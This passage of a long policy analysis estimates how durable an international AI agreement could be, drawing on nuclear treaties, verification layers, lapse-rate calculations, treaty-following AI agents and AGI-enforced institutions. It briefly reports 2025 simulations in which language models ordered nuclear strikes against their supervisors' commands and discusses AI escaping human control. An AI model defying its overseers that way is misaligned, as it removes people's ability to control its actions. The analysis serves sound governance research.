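| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
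| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Hard for third parties to confirm |

Having several layers helps because a cheater must defeat all of them. If each of the six had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it about 98 percent of the time. In practice, they would sometimes fail together. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

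Only the three layers that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. The devices they propose are also meant to reduce the trade-off between transparency and security by analyzing the data confidentially, much as the INF sensor did.

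The system would monitor only for the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it would gradually become less effective as training required less compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that a training run that took 100,000 chips at the start of an agreement would take 1,000 after two years and 100 after three, few enough to fit in a small room.

Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Experts on both sides could check the measurement, but no comparable test can show in advance that an AI model will cause harm. This is an argument for limiting compute, which inspectors can measure, instead of dangerous behavior, although a compute cap would again have the problem of weakening.

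Better detection also would not guarantee that disputes get settled, as the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile showed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, an AI agreement might stay formally in force for years after one side began cheating. It would help if both governments agreed in advance to accept readings from particular sensors, because neither could then easily dismiss them as the other side's secret intelligence.

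### New governments and old quarrels

An AI agreement would be about as exposed to elections as the ABM and INF treaties were. There are 25 American presidential elections in a century. If each had a 5 percent chance of producing a president who would leave the agreement, it would have a 28 percent chance of surviving all 25, even ignoring anything that might happen in China. Some AI companies would also support a president who wanted to leave, and they would have more to gain from it than missile makers did.

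Political change can also help, as it did for New START when Biden took office in 2021. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible. But a permanent agreement gains little from this, because one hostile government can end it and a friendlier successor would have to renegotiate it from the beginning.

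Disputes over other matters would probably threaten an AI agreement more than they threatened nuclear ones. American and Soviet negotiators could discuss missiles separately from most other issues because the two countries traded little and missiles had no civilian customers. AI is tied to trade, export controls and industrial policy, so many more disputes could spill over. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is also the most dangerous point of conflict between the United States and China. A crisis there could end an AI agreement and destroy the chip supply that made it enforceable.

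Verification could make some export restrictions unnecessary. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts the export of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If exporters could check how their customers used the chips, they could sell more of them. China would then have something to lose by leaving an agreement, which it would not have if the agreement only set limits. The alliances in Leeds and Savun's study that also covered trade were more durable, probably for the same reason.

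### What would a cheater win?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, much depends on G, the gain from cheating successfully. Many people believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would gain a lasting advantage. A government that believed this would consider G enormous, and hardly any inspection system would deter it from cheating.

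The belief may be wrong. In the collection edited for RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. Even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. Vaynman and Volpe also expect any lead to be short and uncertain. If all three are right, cheating would bring a real advantage but not victory.

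What governments believe matters more than who is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He doubts that the country will follow this advice, because the companies that shape opinion about AGI want to attract investors and so have strong reasons to exaggerate.

The danger of AI could also help an agreement last. A country that secretly trains an AI system it can't control endangers itself as well as others, while the danger from secretly building more warheads falls mostly on others. Anyone who takes the risk to themselves seriously must subtract it from G, and if it is large enough, cheating isn't worth trying even when nobody is watching. None of the treaties on strategic weapons had this advantage to the same degree, and it is probably the best reason to think that an AI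 agreement could outlast them.

Fear of losing control of AI would deter governments from breaking an agreement only if both sides kept believing in the danger. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11 as shocks that led rivals to cooperate quickly. But fear after a shock tends to fade, and an agreement that prevented disasters would also remove the most convincing evidence that it was needed. A government might also think the danger real but trust its own engineers to avoid it. Fear of losing control would do less to deter a government that wanted AI for designing weapons, since it might expect to keep such a system under control.

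### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI might make states better at keeping their promises than they were in the twentieth century, a possibility that the comparison with past treaties leaves out. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments build treaties into their AI agents, systems that can pursue a goal with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty.

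Suppose AI agents do most of the work in a country's laboratories, and they refuse a minister's order to prepare a training run above the agreed cap. The minister must then find enough people to do the work or build agents without the restriction, and either would take time and might attract notice. The proposal extends the way companies already train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification. Its supporters hope it would make monitoring less intrusive and keep governments from using AI to find loopholes.

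The other side would still have to confirm that every agent in use was treaty-following. A government could show inspectors its treaty-following agents and keep others elsewhere. Checking for that means inspecting the data centers where the agents run, which raises the same trade-off between transparency and security. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for examining the inside of AI models do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

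The proposal also concentrates on agents that governments deploy and leaves aside those of private companies, although private companies lead the development of AI.

Disputes over the treaty's meaning would also continue. Agents trained on the same text might disagree, as American lawyers did over the broad and narrow readings of the ABM Treaty, and a government could train its agents on the reading it preferred. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation, or having a special tribunal make the final decision. A tribunal seems safer, but both governments would have to keep accepting its rulings.

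AI agents that follow treaties could have helped against violations such as Russia's INF missile or the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, so they might keep an agreement working longer. They would do much less to keep it formally in force unless governments also gave up the right to leave. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties by giving proper notice, and New START expired on schedule. A treaty-following agent would have had no reason to object to any of these.

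### Institutions that do not drift

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the much bolder claim that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. One of its examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work. The founders write a constitution and build an AGI that understands it and aims to enforce it. They give the AGI the power to do so and store copies of it in several places. From time to time, they or their successors reload the original and use it to check whether the goals of later versions have changed.

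Keeping the goals intact is the easier part. If five copies of a piece of data each have an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that most of them are corrupted is about 1 in 100,000, and more copies reduce it further. The copies must be far apart so that a single meteorite can't destroy them all. Unlike the parties to the ABM Treaty, later generations could also ask a stored AGI how the founders' rules apply to a case the founders never imagined, so it would preserve more than a written text does.

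The institution must also keep acting on those goals. AI systems that learn from experience might gradually change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a version that has passed its tests, or having many versions with different experience decide hard cases by majority vote. A very cautious institution could stop research that might lead its systems to question their purpose.

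Finally, the institution must survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. This resembles the AI Leviathan that Convergence Analysis describes.

Such an institution would remove several causes of failure. It would have no elections or aging leaders, and it would face no strong outsiders if nearly every power had joined. Its founders would only need to make it stable for a few decades at first, and could use that time to make it more stable. The hazard rate would then fall year after year, as a permanent regime requires.

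Finnveden and colleagues say that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are fairly sure about storing the goals and defending the institution, but less sure that anyone can build AGI that reliably has the intended goals. They acknowledge that when they wrote, people understood less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people. Later tests have not been reassuring. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2025 simulations in which language models ordered nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands. Those models are now old, but an AI enforcing a treaty could not be allowed even one failure of this kind.

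This makes the argument partly circular as an answer to AI risk. One reason for an AI agreement is that nobody yet knows how to build very capable AI that people can trust, and an enforcer of this kind would have to be such an AI. An agreement that prevented these systems would also prevent its own enforcer. A less capable system might be enough for narrower tasks, such as analyzing sensor data from data centers, and Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas could already add a good deal of stability. But such a system would help inspectors, and a treaty would still be needed.

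The politics are no easier, because governments that hesitate to let a few inspectors into their laboratories would have to give an AI system enough power to overrule them. A government willing to do that would probably also have kept an ordinary treaty, at least for a while. The AI would matter later, when it prevented that government's successors from leaving the agreement.

Finnveden and colleagues warn that such an institution could be an existential risk if its founders chose its goals badly. An AI agreement could go wrong this way even if its founders meant well. If they set a cap of 10²⁵ operations, a faithful enforcer might still uphold it long after it had stopped preventing dangerous systems, or after people had learned to build larger ones safely. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic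 votes. People could then correct mistakes, but a future majority that no longer feared AI could also lawfully end the limits.

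## Is the lapse of a limit the same as a disaster?

A treaty can end without disaster, though people who argue against permanent regimes often equate the two. No nuclear war followed the end of the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or New START. However, World War II began less than three years after the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed. In each case it is hard to say how much of what followed was due to the lapse.

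### Missile defense after 2002

The United States put its first long-range interceptors into silos in 2004 and had 44, in Alaska and California, by the end of 2017. That was fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed, although the treaty would still have banned a defense of the whole country. The treaty's lapse did not lead to a large defense for at least two decades. Trump announced plans for one, Golden Dome, only in 2025.

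In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a heavy missile called Sarmat and a maneuvering glide vehicle, as a response to the American withdrawal. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists a long-held fear of American missile defense among Russia's motives for the new weapons, along with national prestige, parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. Much of the program replaces aging Soviet weapons that Russia would have had to replace anyway. The Sarmat was due to enter service in 2018 but was still in testing in May 2026.

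The United States and Russia cut their deployed strategic warheads by more than half under the Moscow Treaty and New START in the 16 years after the US withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The clearest loss was the second START treaty, which Russia abandoned the day after the ABM Treaty lapsed. It would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which are tempting targets in a crisis because one attacking warhead can destroy many. But it had still not entered into force nine years after it was signed.

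China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States in 2002. By 2025 it had deployed about 400 intercontinental missiles, according to Pentagon figures cited in *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026). American defenses probably gave China a reason to build more, since a small arsenal is the easiest to stop. But most of the growth came nearly twenty years after the lapse, when China was also richer and on worse terms with the United States.

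### Intermediate-range missiles after 2019

The United States test-fired a ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty lapsed. Almost five years passed before it sent a launcher for such missiles abroad, to the Philippines in April 2024.

Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States did so there. NATO dismissed the promise because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and on August 4, 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer felt bound by the promise. The promise formally lasted six years, but if NATO was right, Russia was breaking it from the start.

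Debris found in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had also fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, and Kristensen and colleagues note reports of its use as early as 2022. These attacks caused the most direct harm anyone has suffered from a weapon that one of these treaties banned. Yet Russia built the 9M729 while the treaty was in force, and it was already hitting Ukraine with similar missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty had always allowed. The lapse more plausibly led to the American launchers in Asia and Russia's open deployment of the Oreshnik.

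### Ten months without New START

The number of deployed strategic weapons seems to have changed little since February 2026. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American total at about 1,770 warheads that month. The same team estimated that Russia had 1,796 in March, but New START did not count about 200 of these, which were stored at bomber bases. They think Russia is still within the old limits. In October, American ballistic missile submarines still had only 20 of their 24 missile tubes in operation, according to *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026). The navy had closed the other four to comply with New START, and Congress had provided $62 million to start reopening them from March.

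*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) reports that world stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, to 9,745. But this growth came before New START expired, and the treaty never limited warheads in storage.

Those stored warheads would let either country expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists and Kristensen et al. estimate how much each country could add and how long it would take.

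| Force | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks |
| American submarines | 400 to 500 warheads | Many months |
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Probably years |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds of weapons | Hours or days |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 warheads | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | Several years |

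The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* expects both countries to make a modest start on this in the coming years. A Pentagon strategy review could reduce the pressure to do so. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the review would put less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces, a goal that has historically driven arms races. But it would also rely more on tactical weapons, which New START never covered.

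The lapse has also made it harder for each country to interpret what the other is doing. New START prohibited interference with the satellites that each used to check compliance. If an early-warning satellite's sensors stop working now, analysts have more reason to suspect an attack. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military leadership in the New START talks, told CFR that the ranges in intelligence estimates will widen and commanders will probably ask for more weapons. Part of this harm predates the lapse, since inspections and data exchanges had already stopped.

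Ten months is too short a time to judge, and Putin has said that he will reconsider Russia's restraint in 2027.

### Battleships after 1936

Britain began building two battleships on January 1, 1937, the day after the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed. That November Japan started on the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The US Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 20 percent in 1938 and by another 70 percent in 1940.

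Of the four lapses, this one looks most like the start of a disaster. Keeping the limit might have slowed the arms race, but it would hardly have prevented the war. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, three years before it gave notice, and Germany, which had never been a party, was rearming. Japan left because its navy wanted to build more than the treaty allowed. Leaving also put Japan at a disadvantage, because the treaty had restrained American industry, which could build far more ships than Japan's.

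The hostility that ends a treaty also makes war more likely, so harm is more likely to follow a lapse than to be caused by it. A fair test of the harm a lapse causes would compare it with a world in which the parties were just as hostile but the limit still held. Nobody can observe that world, but that comparison is the one that matters when deciding how much to give up to keep a treaty in force.

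### A risk in three parts

The danger from a limit that may not last depends on how likely it is to lapse, how likely serious harm is if it does, and how long the parties take to restore it.

For a rough illustration, take the yearly lapse rate of 2.3 percent estimated from the four treaties on strategic weapons. The chance of at least one lapse within 50 years is

1 − exp(−0.023 × 50),

or about 68 percent. Multiplying this by the chance of disaster given a lapse gives the overall risk, if the limit prevents disaster while it lasts and nobody restores it afterward. The harm figures in this table are invented.

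| Chance of disaster given a lapse (invented) | Overall risk over 50 years | Overall risk if the lapse rate were half as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 50% | 34% | 22% |

Making a lapse less likely to cause disaster reduces the overall risk more here than making lapses less frequent by the same proportion. Halving the chance that a lapse leads to disaster halves the overall risk, but halving the lapse rate cuts it by only about a third, because a lapse within 50 years would still be fairly likely (44 percent).

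We cannot tell from the nuclear record which row is closest to the truth. Three treaties lapsed and no nuclear war followed, but even if each lapse had carried a 50 percent chance of war, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of avoiding it all three times. New START also lapsed less than a year ago, so there has been little time for any harm to follow.

### When the limits come back

If a regime lasts 44 years on average, as the 2.3 percent rate implies, and the parties take five years to restore it each time, it is absent for 5 years out of every 49, or about a tenth of the time. It would be absent 2 percent of the time if they took one year, and 28 percent of the time if they took 17 years.

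The five-year figure is also invented, and it may be optimistic. Binding limits on offensive strategic weapons took 17 years to return after SALT I expired. New START entered into force only 14 months after START I expired, but negotiators had almost finished it when the old treaty ended. Nobody has replaced the ABM Treaty in 24 years or the INF Treaty in seven. Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty in 1936, before the old one lapsed, but Japan stayed out. Within two years, the three countries had to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

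A pledge can take effect much sooner than a treaty. Lewis proposes that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the limit New START set for the United States and Russia. He estimates that all three countries are already below that number, although the latest official American and Russian totals (659 and 540) date from September 2022. No country would have to dismantle anything, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could keep adding them. Russia rejected a similar American proposal in 2009, when START I was about to expire, partly because only a ratified treaty could allow foreign inspectors into the country.

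The November summit in Shenzhen gave slight encouragement to such ideas. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump said China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its own buildup, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

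The share of time without a limit is a good guide to the risk only if the danger is spread evenly over each gap. If the danger comes mostly in the first few months, restoring the limit after five years is too late to prevent most of it.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons a limit would need to reach the capability the limit forbids. The term became widely known through Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would have taken longer.

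Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The negotiators wanted at least a year, to give other governments time to notice and respond. Iran therefore removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also reduced its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and agreed not to enrich beyond 3.67 percent. The last two limits mattered because enrichment gets easier as it proceeds. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of making it weapon-grade.

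The United States left the deal in May 2018, but Iran kept to the main limits for another year before it began to exceed them. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that the breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. As intended, the margin kept the lapse from immediately putting Iran within reach of a bomb. Governments had several years to restore the limits but failed to agree, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants.

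A proposal from September 2026 would design an AI pause on the same principle. Negotiators would first define dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. They would then set the permitted level low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from there to those capabilities. Because that estimate could easily be wrong, they would aim for three years to be fairly sure of getting at least one.

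The permitted level would have to be well below the dangerous one, because AI models help to build their successors and progress may be fastest as they approach it. An authority would also have to adjust the rules. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority might lower the permitted level and order developers to destroy models above it. It might reduce the number of chips each developer may have if someone published a model that was too capable.

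This would probably mean returning to AI that is less capable than what exists now. The proposal assumes that self-improving AI is only a year or two away at the current pace, and it suggests destroying the most capable models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Even that would not set developers back very far, because anyone can download models only six to eight months behind the best.

A breakout time of two or three years may be enough to catch a single cheater while everyone else upholds the pause, but may not be enough after a lapse. Developers would no longer have to hide, so they could use all their chips and move faster than a cheater. Other governments might also be racing instead of trying to stop them. If the parties are equally likely to restore a limit at any moment after it lapses, the chance that they have not restored it by the end of the breakout time is exp(−B/R), where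 B is the breakout time and R is the average time to restore the limit.

| Breakout time | Still no limit, if restoring it takes 1 year on average | Still no limit, if it takes 5 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 95% |
| 1 year | 37% | 82% |
| 3 years | 5% | 55% |
| 10 years | Under 0.01% | 14% |

### A surge or a slow restart?

Those who expect an abrupt lapse argue that the potential for rapid progress would build up during a pause. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations when the largest run a developer could afford is 10²⁷. Companies keep buying better chips for permitted work, and the largest affordable run grows by half each year (an invented rate). When the cap lapses after ten years, a developer can train a model with nearly 6,000 times more compute than the cap allowed, up from 100 times at the start. Developers could also test ideas that had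 accumulated during the pause and work only in large models. The chips would already be in data centers running models for customers, so a company could switch them to training about as fast as an air force can load weapons onto its bombers.

Naval history offers some support for the idea that a technology can leap ahead after a pause. The treaty held back shipbuilding while aircraft kept improving, so carriers were far more powerful weapons by the time the navies expanded. But the United States built its huge carrier fleet because it was at war, and it would have done so even if there had never been a treaty. Clear cases of such a leap are rare. Even a surge might not make up all the lost time, so a dangerous system might still arrive later than it would have without the pause.

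The case for a slow restart depends on what the agreement had limited. If it had prevented the chips from being made, developers would have to rebuild the industry first. A chip factory usually takes longer to build than a large data center, and ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced machines a year. Skilled people would have moved to other work. The Sarmat's long delays show that even a determined government can be slow to replace complicated equipment.

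An AI agreement that limited only training would therefore probably end abruptly, and one that also limited the number of chips would end more slowly. New START was a mix of the two, because it capped spare launchers but left thousands of warheads in storage. Governments would find it much harder to give up chips than spare launchers, because profitable businesses depend on the same chips.

An abrupt end to limits would also matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. A country that has loaded extra warheads still has strong reasons not to use them, and it can unload them after signing a new treaty. An AI system that escapes human control could do harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon, and restoring a cap on training would not bring back copies that had already spread.

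## How long would an AI agreement have to last, and can a strategy rest on a permanent one?

Proposed agreements to limit AI would last anywhere from five years to indefinitely. Their drafters mostly agree about the danger but disagree about how soon researchers could make very capable AI safe and how long governments could stop everyone from building it in the meantime.

### From five years to no end date

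*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains the complete text of a proposed agreement. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all intellectual tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The halt in development could last for decades.

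The agreement has unlimited duration and the usual withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave if "extraordinary events" jeopardize its "supreme interests". But the state would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three or six in the nuclear treaties. During that year it would help inspectors certify that it could not build or run dangerous systems after leaving. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked on superintelligence, the members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

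A state could therefore leave the agreement but not get back what it had given up. This goes beyond the withdrawal clauses that Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. They want this rule because one withdrawal could set off a race, but they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. Making the United States or China dismantle its chip industry as it withdrew would be harder still. The draft mentions some stronger options, such as giving each of the two countries a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or putting important data centers in third countries, where the remaining members could seize them if the owner withdrew.

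Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the limits but do not set a fixed test. They would look for a research field with years of success at alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also want a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further. Amendments would need consensus in a council that at first consists of the United States and China. This rule protects the limits from short-term pressure but allows either country to keep them in place indefinitely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, had the same duration and notice period but let a 15-member council change the training limits by majority vote, which neither country would be likely to accept.

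Finke would begin with a much smaller commitment, a five-year agreement during which a new organization would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members had not agreed on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which measures to take. Unlike the convention, the AI agreement would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

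This design gives researchers time to learn how the limits affect work on safety. It also lets a government easily end the limits by rejecting every proposed condition until the agreement expires. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to end after a fixed term may spend that term preparing to expand.

Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest frontier AI data center took about that long to build. If a state outside the agreement obtained enough chips and started building, members would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues are more worried about what the departing member would do, and a longer notice period would better protect everyone else from that member.

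*A Narrow Path* proposes measures that, if governments carry them out correctly, should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The 20 years is a target for laws and institutions, not the term of a treaty. In the plan's next phase, governments would build an international oversight system that "does not collapse over time", so the plan still depends on something close to a permanent regime.

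*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closest to proposing a permanent ban. It would cover AI that combines high autonomy, broad abilities and intelligence at or above the best human level, and governments would enforce it by capping the computing power used to train and run models. The ban would have no fixed end date, but Aguirre would let humanity build such systems later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) similarly calls for a halt that can last for "years, decades, or centuries".

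The alternative discussed most this year is a limited delay. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments monitor each other's chips, jointly raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and use the AI they permit to work on alignment.

Current diplomacy offers almost nothing on how long an AI agreement should last. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" in which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That aim is permanent, but there is no treaty yet to set a term for it. A week earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a global framework within a year, which is the deadline for writing it rather than how long it would last. The Next Web reported that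 the Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises keeping the two countries' separate, prospective AI dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms control negotiation.

### How likely is each length?

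The table applies two annual lapse rates to these lengths. The first, 2.3 percent, is estimated from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, New START and the NPT. The second, about 4.2 percent, comes from the five treaties that limited the main forces of rival great powers.

| Length | Where it comes from | Chance of lasting, four-treaty rate | Chance of lasting, great-power rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Finke's first term | 89% | 81% |
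| 7 years | The same with the extension | 85% | 75% |
| 10 years | The delay proposed by the AI Futures Project | 80% | 66% |
| 20 years | *A Narrow Path* | 64% | 44% |
| 30 years | A long halt, as its advocates and critics discuss it | 51% | 29% |
| 100 years | A century-long halt, which Barnett and Scher allow for | 10% | 2% |

An agreement that expires on schedule has not failed, so the first two rows concern the chance that nobody ends the agreement early. If only withdrawals count as failures, and they occur at a rate of 1.5 percent a year, Finke's agreement would have a 93 percent chance of completing its first five years.

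The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two columns. For a 20-year agreement, the 95 percent interval around the four-treaty rate gives a chance of survival between 27 and 91 percent. These figures are also measured from the day an agreement enters into force, so they leave out the possibility that governments never conclude one.

An agreement could also stay in force for 30 years but stop working long before then. Scher and colleagues warn that as training gets cheaper, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so they would also ban research on better training methods. They think such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But no treaty in the sample had to suppress a whole line of civilian research, so the survival rates may be too optimistic for an agreement that does.

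The unusual exit terms could have the opposite effect. Before leaving the ABM or INF treaty, no government had to dismantle the industry that could build the forbidden weapons. If leaving an AI agreement meant losing their chips, governments might leave less often, but they might also be less willing to join.

### Buying time for a solution

A temporary agreement is enough if it lasts until somebody finds a lasting solution. Suppose the agreement has a constant yearly chance h of lapsing and researchers have a constant yearly chance s of finding the solution. If both are small, the chance that the solution comes first is

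s / (s + h).

The average times to find a solution in this table are invented, since nobody knows the real figure.

| Average time to find a solution | Found before a lapse, four-treaty rate | Found before a lapse, great-power rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 71% |
| 20 years | 69% | 55% |
| 50 years | 47% | 32% |
| 100 years | 31% | 19% |

An agreement that will probably lapse within a century could still give researchers a good chance of success if the problem takes ten or twenty years to solve, but not if it takes a hundred.

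This is roughly why the AI Futures Project wants to move fairly quickly. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments should finish what they want to do with an AI agreement "within a decade or two", since the START treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran deal barely two years. The project also estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret program using those chips might need somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Cheating would become easier every year as training got cheaper, and a long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

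The project calls the alternative, a complete halt, Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that even a well-run version of Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". If that means an even chance within ten years, it implies a lapse rate of 6.9 percent a year, three times the four-treaty rate and slightly above its 95 percent interval. The project's own example, the START treaties, covers about thirty years. A halt could well be more fragile than a limit on missiles, because countries would have to give up more, but the treaty record alone doesn't support such a short lifespan.

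### A long halt or controlled development?

Advocates of a long halt and advocates of controlled development have argued about this at length online. One advocate of controlled development said that such a regime often broke down in their team's war games, and favored making it harder for countries to leave.

The remark included no figures, and war game results are hard to convert into a yearly risk of failure. War games are good for finding ways an agreement could fail, but players usually expect a crisis, and a game compresses years of ordinary compliance into a few hours. The result supports strengthening the exit terms more than it supports an estimate of how long the agreement would last.

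The two sides disagree more sharply about how much AI could help solve the problem. Supporters of controlled development expect that people could safely get a lot of alignment research out of AI much more capable than today's if they kept it in guarded data centers. They accept that a halt might need to last for decades, but say nobody knows that it must. They think researchers need capable models to study, and that extra time alone would do little to make up for not having them.

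Supporters of a halt reply that AI able to do the hard parts of this research would already be too dangerous to trust. Scher and colleagues add that the first human-level systems may not solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be riskier to build. One supporter pointed out that safety researchers could ask the governing body for more computing power.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose that finding a solution would take ten years on average under controlled development and fifty under a halt. At the four-treaty rate, the chance of finding it before the treaty lapses is 82 percent with controlled development and 47 percent with a halt. Controlled development is then the better choice unless its chance of causing a catastrophe along the way is above about 42 percent. If finding a solution under a halt would take only twenty years on average,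 that threshold falls to about 16 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest why reasonable people who agree on how long a treaty will last can still choose different plans.

Controlled development might also make the treaty less stable. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to the Chinese one within ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Leeds and Savun found that alliances were more likely to end early after much smaller shifts in power. The plan would address this by confining AI-assisted growth to special zones that both countries monitor, which would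 require another major agreement between them.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan simplifies American politics. In the plan, an alarmed president quickly brings the AI companies into line and commits the country to a decade-long regime. The president's successors would have to keep that commitment through at least two more elections, probably while much of the population was losing its jobs.

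Some proposals fall between the two plans. A contributor to *AI 2040* would let research continue but tightly restrict the supply of chips, and thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. Others would destroy many of the existing chips, so that the race would not restart immediately if the deal collapsed. The scenario places China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could more easily threaten them. If the deal ended, each owner would be expected to destroy its chips before the other side could take them. The threat is meant to remove the benefit of leaving the deal, but it could also make a diplomatic crisis much more dangerous.

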